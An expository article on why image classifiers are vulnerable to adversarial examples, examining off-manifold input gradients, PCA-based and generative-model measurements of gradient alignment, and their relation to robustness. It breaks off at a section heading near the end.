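# Off-manifold input gradients in image classifiers and adversarial vulnerability

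## Input gradients, adversarial examples and the few directions in which images vary

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Networks that classify new photographs accurately can still misclassify photographs that someone has deliberately altered very slightly. Researchers have known about these adversarial examples since 2013 and have proposed several explanations. One starts from the observation that photographs differ from each other mainly along a small number of directions in the space of all possible pixel arrays, while a trained classifier's output often changes fastest along other directions.

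Bouchet and Vidal (2025) give a typical example in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*. ResNet18, a widely used network with 1,000 classes, correctly classified a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 88% confidence. They then altered the photograph to make the network classify it as "crane", changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered photograph looks identical to the original, but ResNet18 classifies it as "crane" with nearly 100% confidence.

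The limit of 0.01 restricts how far each pixel value may move, but the outcome also depends on which values go up and which go down. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) shows a photograph of a banana that a similar network, ResNet-50, classifies as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile after three different changes within the same limit. Random changes of that size seldom have such an effect. An image for ResNet18 is a point in a space with 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 dimensions, one per pixel value, and a perturbation is a vector in that space. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that in a space of many dimensions, a random step has little chance of heading straight for the boundary between two classes. We therefore need to find the direction of the Samoyed's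 perturbation.

### Gradients, norms and attacks

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a network's output, or of its loss, with respect to each pixel value, with the network's weights held fixed. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. Training instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights. If g is the input gradient of the loss at an image x, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately the dot product g·δ, so only the component of δ along g has a first-order effect.

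Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Tanay and Griffin note that changing one corner pixel by ε gives the same L-infinity norm as changing the whole image by ε. But for an input of ResNet18's size, changing all the values by ε instead of just one makes the L2 norm about 388 times larger.

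The norm also determines the best direction of attack. Under an L2 limit, the step that raises the loss most, to first order, is along g. Under an L-infinity limit, it changes every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, they changed GoogLeNet's classification of a panda photograph. The label went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

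An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) formally define the attacker's goal as finding, for an image x with correct class c\*, a change δ with norm at most ε such that the most probable class at x + δ is not c\*. A targeted attack, like the one on the Samoyed, also specifies the wrong class. The change does not have to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses, although it often is when ε is small enough. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.03.

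Standard training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on unmodified images. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches for an adversarial example by taking repeated gradient steps, moving the image back to the nearest point in the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training images and trains the model on the altered copies with their original labels.

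Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the limit causes an error. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers report the share that survives a set of strong attacks, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% for one network after standard training on CIFAR-10. One of the most robust of the 18 networks they compared reached a robust accuracy of 71.07%. They regard the problem of adversarial vulnerability as unsolved after more than a decade of work.

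### How few directions hold most of the variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of images varies most. An image of only two pixels, side by side, can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the pixels' brightnesses. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the points for many such images form a long thin cloud around the diagonal. Most of the variation runs along the diagonal (both pixels lighter or both darker) and little runs across it (one lighter, the other darker). PCA finds those two directions and measures the spread along each.

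The general procedure is the same. Write each of N images as a vector x of D numbers, and let m be the average image. The variance along a unit vector v is the average, over the collection, of the square of v·(x − m). PCA chooses v₁ to make this variance as large as possible, then v₂ to make it as large as possible among directions perpendicular to v₁, and continues until it has D perpendicular directions. These turn out to be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

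C = (1/N) Σ (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ,

and the eigenvalue λᵢ equals the variance along vᵢ. The first d directions span the d-dimensional principal subspace, which holds a fraction (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/(λ₁ + … + λ_D) of the total variance.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted the principal components needed to account for most of the variance in two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels), but 98 components account for 90% of their variance and 216 for 95%. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 dimensions, the corresponding numbers are 86 and 153. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, found that 300 components account for 96.85%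 of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 800 for 99.40%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they needed 400 components for 90%, 1,241 for 95% and 6,351 for 99%.

Variance drops steeply across the principal directions of CIFAR-10. The first 98 directions account for an average of 0.9% of the variance each. The 2,856 directions after the 216th together account for the last 5%, an average of less than 0.002% each, or some 500 times less. However, PCA does not use labels, so a "low-variance feature", meaning a direction in which images differ little, may still separate cats from dogs very well.

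Studies of where adversarial perturbations lie relative to the data mostly find them outside the main directions in which images vary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the top principal components contribute very little to the perturbations, and that individual components in the middle of the ranking contribute the most. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximated the set of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. It then split PGD perturbations into a part along this set and a part leading away from it. The part along the set was small and made visual sense. On a handwritten 8, for example, it darkened strokes to open the loops and leave a 2. The part leading away from the set was larger and hard to interpret.

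Both results support the claim that adversarial perturbations are "off-manifold", but they measure different things. The PCA result concerns one flat subspace fitted to a whole collection of images, while the autoencoder result concerns a surface whose orientation may differ from image to image.

### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

The data manifold is the low-dimensional, possibly curved set near which real images lie. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, its estimated dimension is at most a few tens. Researchers use "off-manifold" in at least three senses when describing a gradient or a perturbation.

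Melamed and colleagues use the strictest definition of off-manifold. They assume that every data point lies exactly in a linear subspace, and they call a direction off-manifold if it is perpendicular to that subspace. For example, if a pixel is black in every image of a collection, brightening that pixel moves an image in an off-manifold direction. This takes the image away from all real examples of every class at once, so it gives no reason to change the label. The assumption makes proofs tractable, but the PCA figures show that it holds only approximately for real photographs, which have a small amount of variance outside the main subspace.

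Tanay and Griffin focus on directions of low variance, with zero variance as the extreme case. In this sense, being off-manifold is a matter of degree. A sharp cutoff requires choosing a number of principal components d and counting every component after the d-th as off-manifold, so the answer depends on d. PCA measures this version directly.

The third usage accounts for the manifold's curvature. At a point x on a manifold, the tangent space contains the velocities of all smooth curves that pass through x without leaving the manifold, and the normal space contains the directions perpendicular to those. In this usage, off-manifold directions are the normal directions, which change as x moves. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assigns a curved manifold to each class. The manifold of real images is unknown, so experimenters use a model of it. For example,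 *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) takes it to be the set of images that a decoder network can produce.

A parabola shows how much these can differ. Suppose the data are points on the curve y = x²/2, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, drawn on a flat sheet of paper in three-dimensional space. No straight line contains all the points, so the smallest flat space that does is the whole sheet, which leaves out only the direction perpendicular to the paper. The variance is 1/3 along x and 1/45 along y, so the horizontal direction holds 15/16 of the total, and PCA with one component counts the horizontal as on-manifold and the vertical as off-manifold. The tangent to the curve is horizontal at the bottom and rises to 45 degrees at the right-hand end, (1, ½).

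| Small step | Exact subspace | PCA, one component | Curved manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, from (0, 0) | on | off | off |
| Vertical, from (1, ½) | on | off | half on, half off |
| Horizontal, from (1, ½) | on | on | half on, half off |
| Out of the paper, from any point | off | off | off |

"Half" refers to the squared length of the step. All three give the same answer only for the direction in which the data do not vary at all. The example also shows how a direction with low variance can still matter for classification. Suppose a point belongs to class A when y is above 1/8 and to class B otherwise. A single threshold on the vertical coordinate, which has 1/16 of the variance, separates the classes perfectly, while no single threshold on the horizontal coordinate can, because class A occupies both ends of the curve.

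Li and colleagues define their hypothesis in terms of tangent and normal spaces, but test it by computing the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in a PCA subspace. They note that this subspace can be much larger than the true manifold. The subspace then includes directions normal to the manifold, and the measurement understates how much of the gradient is off-manifold. A subspace with too few components causes the opposite error because it excludes directions along which the manifold extends.

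### What the training data leave open

Li and colleagues give a simple argument for why a classifier might respond to off-manifold directions. Suppose all training and test images lie on a manifold M, and let h be a classifier's prediction function. If e is any function that equals zero everywhere on M, then h and h + e give the same output for every one of these images, so they have the same training loss and test accuracy. Away from M, they can differ by any amount.

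If the classes on the parabola are now left and right, a classifier can separate them by the sign of the score h = x. From the point (1, ½), an attacker has to move a distance of 1 to reach the boundary at x = 0. Adding e = 100(y − x²/2) to the score changes no decision on the data, because e is zero everywhere on the curve, but a downward step of just over 0.01 from (1, ½) now reverses the classifier's answer. Testing only on points of the curve cannot distinguish the two classifiers, and a larger training set would not help, because more points on M give no information about the values elsewhere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the same gap in terms of dimension. To resist perturbations of size ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and that tube has as many dimensions as the pixel space, however few the manifold has.

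Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe adversarial vulnerability in terms of the boundary a human would draw between classes and the one a network learns. Training pulls the learned boundary towards the human one where there are data, but elsewhere the learned boundary is an extrapolation. They show a handwritten 5 with faint changes to the background, which a person still reads as a 5 but their network classifies as a 3.

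Real images vary a little in nearly every direction, so the data constrain a model in the directions of small variation, but only weakly. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, quantify this for linear regression when the correct answer does not depend on the off-manifold coordinate. If that coordinate is zero in every example, every value of its weight fits equally well. If it has a small standard deviation σ, there is a single best-fitting weight, but with N examples chance correlations give it a size of order 1/(σ√N). Just to keep the weight from growing as σ shrinks, N must increase in proportion to 1/σ². With σ = 0.01, that means on the order of ten thousand examples for one irrelevant coordinate.

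Tanay and Griffin obtain a similar result for a flat class boundary. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data have zero variance does not change how any point is classified. When the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction reclassifies only 0.2% of the points.

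The argument shows that a classifier can be accurate on the data and still be severely vulnerable, but it does not show that training produces such a classifier. The function e could also be zero everywhere, so something about the network, the data or the training procedure has to select a bad e. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments on input size that support a compatible view, that high-dimensional geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial vulnerability.

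The three meanings of off-manifold matter here too. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a large gradient along it can only be something that training failed to remove. If the data vary slightly in that direction, training may have produced the gradient because the slight variation predicts the label well. Li and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. In their ideal case, the input gradient at every image lies in the tangent space, so a small step off the manifold has no first-order effect on the prediction. They hypothesize that ordinary training ends up near the opposite extreme, where the gradient's component normal to the manifold is much larger than its tangent component, and they call this gradient leaking.

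## Measuring how much of a gradient lies outside the data's main directions

Nobody knows the tangent spaces for real photographs, so tests of the gradient leaking hypothesis have to estimate them. Li and colleagues use a principal subspace, and other researchers use generative image models. With either method, most of the gradient lies outside the estimated tangent space after standard training. The same is true of a random direction, so we have to compare each measurement with the value expected by chance.

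### The PCA proportion

Let v₁, …, v_D be the principal directions of the training images, in order of decreasing variance. For each image, compute the input gradient g of the loss and take its dot product with each direction. The squares of these D components add up to the squared length of g. The PCA proportion is the share that comes from the first d directions:

α_d(g) = [(g·v₁)² + … + (g·v_d)²] / ‖g‖².

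Li and colleagues average this fraction over the images in a dataset. Because they divide by each gradient's squared length before averaging, images with tiny gradients count as much as images with large ones. The average, α_d, never falls as d increases, and it reaches 1 at d = D. By this measure, the off-manifold share is 1 − α_d.

In the example of images with two pixels, the first principal direction is the diagonal, v₁ = (1, 1)/√2. Suppose a network's gradient at some image is g = (3, −1). Then g·v₁ = √2 and the squared length of g is 10, so α₁ = 2/10 = 0.2. The other 80% of the squared length is perpendicular to the diagonal.

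The D components of a random direction all have the same average square, so each contributes 1/D of the squared length on average, and the chance value of α_d is d/D. For CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, this is 0.098 at d = 300 and 0.260 at d = 800. Individual random directions stay close to these averages, with standard deviations of about 0.008 and 0.011.

### Photographs and faces

Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, a DenseNet with 5.92% test error and a Wide-ResNet with 9.08%. They also trained a ResNet-50 on CASIA-WebFace, which has 455,594 face images of 10,575 people, and used several pretrained ImageNet networks. The table compares some of their results with chance.

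| Data and network | d | Share of image variance | α_d | Chance (d/D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 300 | 96.85% | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 300 | 96.85% | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 800 | 99.40% | 0.273 | 0.260 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 800 | 99.40% | 0.352 | 0.260 |
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet-50 | 600 | 96.56% | 0.102 | 0.016 |
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet-50 | 1,200 | 98.22% | 0.226 | 0.032 |
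| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 400 | 90% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 400 | 90% | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,241 | 95% | 0.102 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6,351 | 99% | 0.449 | 0.169 |

On CIFAR-10, the top 300 directions contain nearly all the variance of the images but only about 5% of the gradient's squared length. This is roughly half the share expected for a random direction, so something about the network or its training must reduce the gradient's share in these directions. In the top d = 800 directions, the DenseNet gradient's share is about the same as a random direction's, while the Wide-ResNet gradient's share is well above it.

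Subtracting one row from another shows that the gradient is most concentrated in directions of intermediate variance. Directions 301 to 800 hold only 2.55% of the variance in the images, but they hold 23% of the DenseNet gradient and 30% of the Wide-ResNet gradient, compared with 16% expected by chance. The remaining 2,272 directions hold slightly less than their chance share. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* reports the same pattern for adversarial perturbations.

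For ImageNet, the chance value depends on image size. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 112 × 112 pixels before running PCA, so D is 37,632. ResNet-50 normally takes 224 × 224 images, which would make D four times larger and the chance values four times smaller. Even with the smaller D, the ImageNet values match or exceed chance, and the face network's values are six or seven times chance. So the gradient falls below chance only in the top 300 directions of CIFAR-10.

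Li and colleagues instead compare the gradients with the images. On ImageNet, 400 directions contain 90% of the variance of the images but only 1% or 2% of the gradient of a standard network. This supports their hypothesis as they state it, but a random vector in a space with so many dimensions would also have a much larger component outside these directions than within them. The ImageNet figures therefore don't show that training pushes the gradient away from the main directions, and they are compatible with training weakly pulling it towards them.

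Li and colleagues plotted the average share of the gradient along each principal direction. On all three datasets, the share for most networks first rises and then falls as the variance decreases. They find this intriguing because directions ranked around 100th seem as if they should be useful for classification. In the ResNet-50 figures, the first 400 directions have 1.9 times the share expected by chance, the next 841 have 3.7 times, and those after the 6,351st have 0.7 times. In two adversarially trained networks, the share falls steadily from the first direction on.

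Li and colleagues applied the same formula to adversarial perturbations. They used an iterative attack to look for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed each image's classification, and computed its PCA proportion for every d. On CIFAR-10 and the faces, the curve is almost identical to the gradient's. This suggests that the perturbations largely follow the gradient at the original image, so we can use the gradient to estimate roughly where the perturbation lies.

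### What a flat subspace can miss

The choice of d can reverse the conclusion. The DenseNet gradient is far below chance at d = 300 and slightly above it at d = 800. Choosing d to capture a fixed share of the variance, such as 95% or 99%, is less arbitrary, but there is no reason to expect either threshold to give the manifold's dimension.

The subspace may also contain off-manifold directions, and *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) warns that this is especially likely when the data manifold is curved. The top 300 directions of CIFAR-10 probably include many off-manifold directions, since the manifold's estimated dimension is far below 300.

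A PCA measurement can also make the opposite error, counting much of a change along the manifold as off-manifold. Suppose a camera turns very slightly, shifting everything in the photograph sideways. The shifted image is still a natural photograph, so the change runs along the manifold. But it alters pixel values most at sharp edges, and such fine detail lies largely in low-variance directions, which the measurement treats as off-manifold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is "rather rough", and suggest estimating the local tangent space with a generative model in future work.

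### Eight ImageNet networks

If the PCA proportion matters for robustness, networks with a larger proportion should be harder to attack. Li and colleagues tested this on eight ImageNet networks, using the first 1,000 validation images. Four had standard training and four came from attempts to make networks robust. For each network, they computed the mean L2 norm of the perturbations their attack found.

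| Network | Training or defence | α₄₀₀ | α₆₃₅₁ | 1 / mean gradient norm | Mean perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | standard | 0.011 | 0.333 | 0.115 | 0.199 |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 0.020 | 0.449 | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| ResNet-152 | standard | 0.021 | 0.465 | 0.157 | 0.306 |
| VGG-16 | standard | 0.018 | 0.628 | 0.272 | 0.262 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | trained on other networks' adversarial examples | 0.037 | 0.559 | 0.264 | 1.084 |
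| Ensemble | denoises the image first | 0.014 | 0.314 | 0.248 | 0.540 |
| ResNet-152 | large-scale adversarial training | 0.145 | 0.588 | 1.535 | 1.952 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising layers | large-scale adversarial training | 0.152 | 0.612 | 1.743 | 2.332 |

Li and colleagues then fitted a straight line predicting the perturbation norm from the square root of α_d. This square root is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length, which equals the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. R-squared, the share of the variation in perturbation norm that the line accounts for, was 0.940 at d = 400. It was 0.904 when the predictor was the inverse of the mean gradient norm, which would be the natural choice if only the gradient's size mattered. They conclude that α₄₀₀ is the better indicator of robustness.

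The evidence for this is weak because the two networks with large-scale adversarial training lie far from the rest on every measure except α₆₃₅₁, and one is a modified version of the other. Any quantity that is much higher for those two will give a high R-squared. Repeating the regression on the published values without them gives an R-squared of about 0.60 for the square root of α₄₀₀ and 0.31 for the inverse gradient norm. Removing Inception-ResNet-v2 as well lowers the 0.60 to about 0.03 for the remaining five networks. The two most robust networks have both smaller gradients and gradients that lie more in the main directions, but eight networks are too few to separate the two effects.

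The fit also depends on d. R-squared falls to 0.878 at d = 1,241 and to 0.319 at d = 6,351. At d = 6,351, VGG-16 has the highest proportion of the eight networks, even though small perturbations fool it. Li and colleagues suggest that the fit worsens because the true dimension of the manifold is much smaller than 1,241. They may be right, but they chose these three values of d by their share of the variance, and the data don't show that 400 is the right one.

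Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include a clear exception to the pattern. A DenseNet trained with their defence, which alters the training images, had an α₃₀₀ of 0.942 and a mean perturbation norm of 0.308, while an adversarially trained DenseNet had a lower α₃₀₀ of 0.416 but a higher mean norm of 0.664. They attribute this partly to attacks that stay within the manifold, which their hypothesis does not cover, and partly to the roughness of the PCA approximation.

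### Tangent spaces from generative models

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) estimates a separate tangent space for each image. It uses autoencoders, which compress each image into k numbers, called its latent code, and then reconstruct the image from that code with a decoder. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions. Differentiating the output pixels with respect to each number in the code gives k vectors, which span the tangent space of that surface.

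For handwritten digits, they went further and made a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose decoder can also turn random codes into plausible images, then used it to generate new digits and a second network to label them. The resulting dataset, MNIST32, lies on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. For photographs and medical images, good random samples would have required a very large latent space, so they passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions with their original labels.

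Their measure is the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space divided by the gradient's full length. Its chance value is about √(k/D). Unlike the PCA proportion, it is not squared, so we need to square it before comparing it with α_d. On MNIST32, the mean for a network with standard training was 0.31, which is roughly 0.10 when squared, compared with a squared chance value of 0.01. About 90% of the gradient's squared length was therefore off-manifold, even though the on-manifold share was ten times the chance value.

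Bordt and colleagues report that the gradient's measured value exceeded chance on all six of their datasets: MNIST32, an enlarged version of it, handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. The X-ray result is uncertain because they give the chance value as 0.20, but the dimensions they list, a latent code of 7,168 numbers for images of 57,344 pixels, imply 0.35.

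They were studying feature attributions, which assign each pixel a number for its importance to the network's decision. The gradient is the simplest attribution, and they compared it with three methods that modify it:

- Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank or other reference image to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
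- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

All three attribution methods generally had a larger fraction in the tangent space than the gradient itself, although SmoothGrad brought no improvement on MNIST32. Input × Gradient did best on MNIST32, with a mean fraction of 0.40, and on CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad did best on the letters, X-rays and retinas. These methods change the attribution but not the network's sensitivity. Adversarial training changes the network, and it raised the gradient's mean fraction on MNIST32 from 0.31 to 0.68. It also raised the fraction on the other three datasets where Bordt and colleagues plot the comparison.

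Bordt and colleagues showed participants the tangent and normal parts of MNIST32 attributions. Participants chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 trials and never chose the normal part. So the decomposition separates visible structure from what looks like noise, at least for digits on a known manifold.

On CIFAR-10, the tangent-space measurement is above chance and the PCA measurement is below it. In the images that Bordt and colleagues used for another part of their user study, the average fraction of the gradient in the tangent space was 0.27, or about 0.07 when squared. Chance for their 144-dimensional tangent space is 0.047. Li and colleagues found 0.040 and 0.056 in the subspace of the top 300 principal directions, where chance is 0.098. Tangent spaces that change from image to image may capture edges and other details that these 300 directions leave out. The training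 data also differed. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on autoencoder reconstructions, which had lost some fine detail, so the classifier had less of that detail to learn from.

The most recent measurements, from 2025, are closer to chance. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* estimates tangent spaces for 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The unsquared fraction was about 0.15 for VGG16 and 0.18 for FaceNet, a face-recognition network. With 256 latent numbers and 12,288 pixel values, the chance value is 0.144. Measurements on artificial faces, with tangent spaces from two other generators, were also only slightly above chance.

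| Data and network | Mean fraction | Squared | Chance, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32, standard training | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| MNIST32, adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions, VGG16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.047 |
| Celebrity faces, VGG16 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Celebrity faces, FaceNet | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.021 |

All of these figures depend on the generative model. A latent space that is too small or too large leads to the same errors as a principal subspace with too few or too many components. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* acknowledges that its autoencoder may overestimate the manifold's dimension. If k = D, every direction can be tangent and the fraction is always 1. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best variational autoencoders of the time needed latent spaces nearly as large as the images, which made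 them useless for this purpose.

Accurate reconstructions do not guarantee accurate tangent spaces. Suppose the true manifold is the horizontal line y = 0 and a model has learned the curve y = 0.01 sin(100x). The curve is never more than 0.01 from the line, but its slope reaches 1, so in places its tangent is wrong by 45 degrees. The 2025 face study supports its choice of autoencoder by showing that the reconstructions closely resemble the originals. This is evidence that the learned surface is in the right place, but weaker evidence that its tangents are right. MNIST32 avoids this problem because the decoder itself generated the data, but its digits are artificial.

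Even a perfect measurement of how much of a gradient lies off the manifold may not show whether an adversarial example is near. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy while its gradient lies in the tangent space at about half the data points and in the normal space at the other half. In their example, the data lie on a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the rest, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. A classifier with the widest possible margin has a gradient along the first axis everywhere, so the gradient is on-manifold where the curve runs parallel to that axis and off-manifold where it runs perpendicular. Most of the points with an off-manifold gradient are ½ from the boundary, and the points closest to the boundary all have an on-manifold gradient.

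### How the share changes during training

On CIFAR-10, α₃₀₀ and α₈₀₀ are low before training, peak after the first pass through the training images, and then decline. Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall on the face dataset, but the rise lasted several passes. They suggest it lasted longer because the face dataset is much larger. They think a network first learns from large-scale features and later from fainter ones that also predict the label.

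Bordt and colleagues observed a similar curve on MNIST32 with their tangent-space measure. The fraction starts at chance, rises quickly in the first steps of training, and then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Since they knew the manifold exactly, this decline can't be an artefact of fitting a flat subspace to curved data. Adversarial training prevented the decline. After also training a network on random labels, they concluded that networks learn some properties of the manifold from the images alone.

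The decline may not be universal. In the 2025 face study, the fraction stayed fairly steady across versions of VGG16 saved at different points in training, although their accuracy differed. But the values were so close to chance that the fraction had little room to fall.

The on-manifold share of the gradient rises and then falls during training, which weighs against the idea that the off-manifold part is only what was there before training. If it were, the share should keep growing as training adds to the on-manifold part. Instead, the off-manifold part grows relative to the on-manifold part while the network is still learning. The share doesn't measure the absolute size of either part, though, so the on-manifold part could also be shrinking.

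### A dimension computed from the training images

Another method measures how many directions in pixel space a network has used. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, starts from the fact that each step of gradient descent adds up contributions from individual training images, so the trained network's output for a test image equals its output before training plus the contributions from every training image at every step. Bell differentiates this sum with respect to the pixels of each training image. This gives a vector for each training image that describes how the prediction for the test image would respond to a small change in that training image.

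For MNIST, stacking these vectors, summed over the ten classes, gives a matrix with 60,000 rows and 784 columns. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions among the rows, much as PCA does for images. Bell takes the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation as the dimension of the "signal manifold", the surface on which the data lie as the model represents them, as distinct from the data manifold itself. This dimension is about 94 for MNIST and 1,064 for CIFAR-10. In a test with three clusters of points in a 100-dimensional space, the method estimated two or three dimensions.

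By the same 95% criterion, the signal manifold has fewer dimensions than the principal subspace of the images for the digits (94 against 153) but about five times as many for the photographs (1,064 against 216). This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 gradients lie largely beyond the top 300 directions, but the comparison is indirect. A large signal dimension shows that a prediction depends on many directions in the training images. It doesn't identify the direction in which changing the test image would alter the prediction most, which an attacker needs to know.

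The estimate also depends on the 95% cutoff. The matrix for MNIST has full rank in practice, so with a cutoff of 100% the dimension would be 784, including pixels that are always black. Bell's formula also treats the network's weights at each step as fixed during differentiation, so the estimate leaves out how changing a training image early on would alter all the later weights.

### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

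Nearly all of these measurements are of convolutional networks of modest size. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a PCA proportion or a tangent-space fraction for large pretrained models or for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

The nearest evidence is about spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. Smooth shading has low frequency and fine texture has high frequency. Li and colleagues displayed the top principal directions of their datasets as images and found that directions with more variance tend to have lower frequency. Frequency can therefore be used as a crude substitute for PCA rank.

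*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studies CLIP, a large model pretrained to match images with captions. It reports that the gradient is concentrated in middle and high frequencies and that attacks restricted to low frequencies are inefficient. Filtering out the middle and high frequencies abruptly changed CLIP's internal representations of adversarial examples, while those of unmodified images were more stable. The gradient's concentration in these frequencies resembles its concentration in middling directions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But low frequencies make up only a small part of the pixel space, so a random direction would also lie mostly outside them. The frequency result therefore needs a chance baseline, as the PCA proportion does.

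## How an off-manifold gradient brings the decision boundary close

The PCA proportion describes a gradient's direction, but an attacker also needs to know how far an image must move before its classification changes. That distance depends on the gradient's length and on how strongly the network favours the correct class.

### The distance to the boundary

Let f(x) be the network's raw score for the correct class minus its score for one other class, before the network turns scores into probabilities. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of points where f = 0. Let g now be the input gradient of f, rather than of the loss. For a small perturbation δ,

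f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ.

To reach the boundary, the attacker needs g·δ = −f(x). A perturbation of a given length lowers the score most when it points directly against g, so the shortest one that reaches the boundary points that way and has length

|f(x)| / ‖g‖.

A network with ten classes has nine such boundaries around each image, and the attacker can choose the nearest.

Now suppose the attacker may only move within the d-dimensional principal subspace. The part of g perpendicular to this subspace has a dot product of zero with every permitted perturbation, so only the projection of g onto the subspace counts. By the definition of the PCA proportion, the projection's length is √α_d ‖g‖. The shortest permitted perturbation therefore has length |f(x)| / (√α_d ‖g‖), which gives

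distance in all directions = √α_d × distance within the principal subspace.

Li and colleagues state the same relation using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space.

For Inception-v3, the proportion of 0.011 at d = 400 gives a factor of about 0.10, so the boundary is about ten times closer when the attacker can leave the subspace. For the adversarially trained ResNet-152, 0.145 gives a factor of about 0.38. However, Inception-v3's proportion is no lower than chance, so restricting an attacker to 400 of 37,632 directions would put the boundary about ten times farther away even if training had no bias toward off-manifold directions.

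The factor compares two distances for one network, so it doesn't show whether the off-manifold part has brought the boundary closer. Suppose f(x) = 1 and the gradient's on-manifold part has length 1. Adding an off-manifold part of length 9.5 lowers the proportion from 1 to 0.011 and the distance from 1 to about 0.10. But if the gradient has a total length of 1 and an on-manifold part of length 0.105, the proportion is also 0.011 and the boundary is still at distance 1. A low proportion therefore means the boundary has moved closer only if the off-manifold part made the gradient longer instead of replacing some of the on-manifold part.

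The relation also applies only to the L2 norm. Under an L-infinity limit, the first-order distance to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives, and α_d does not determine that sum.

### When the estimate fails

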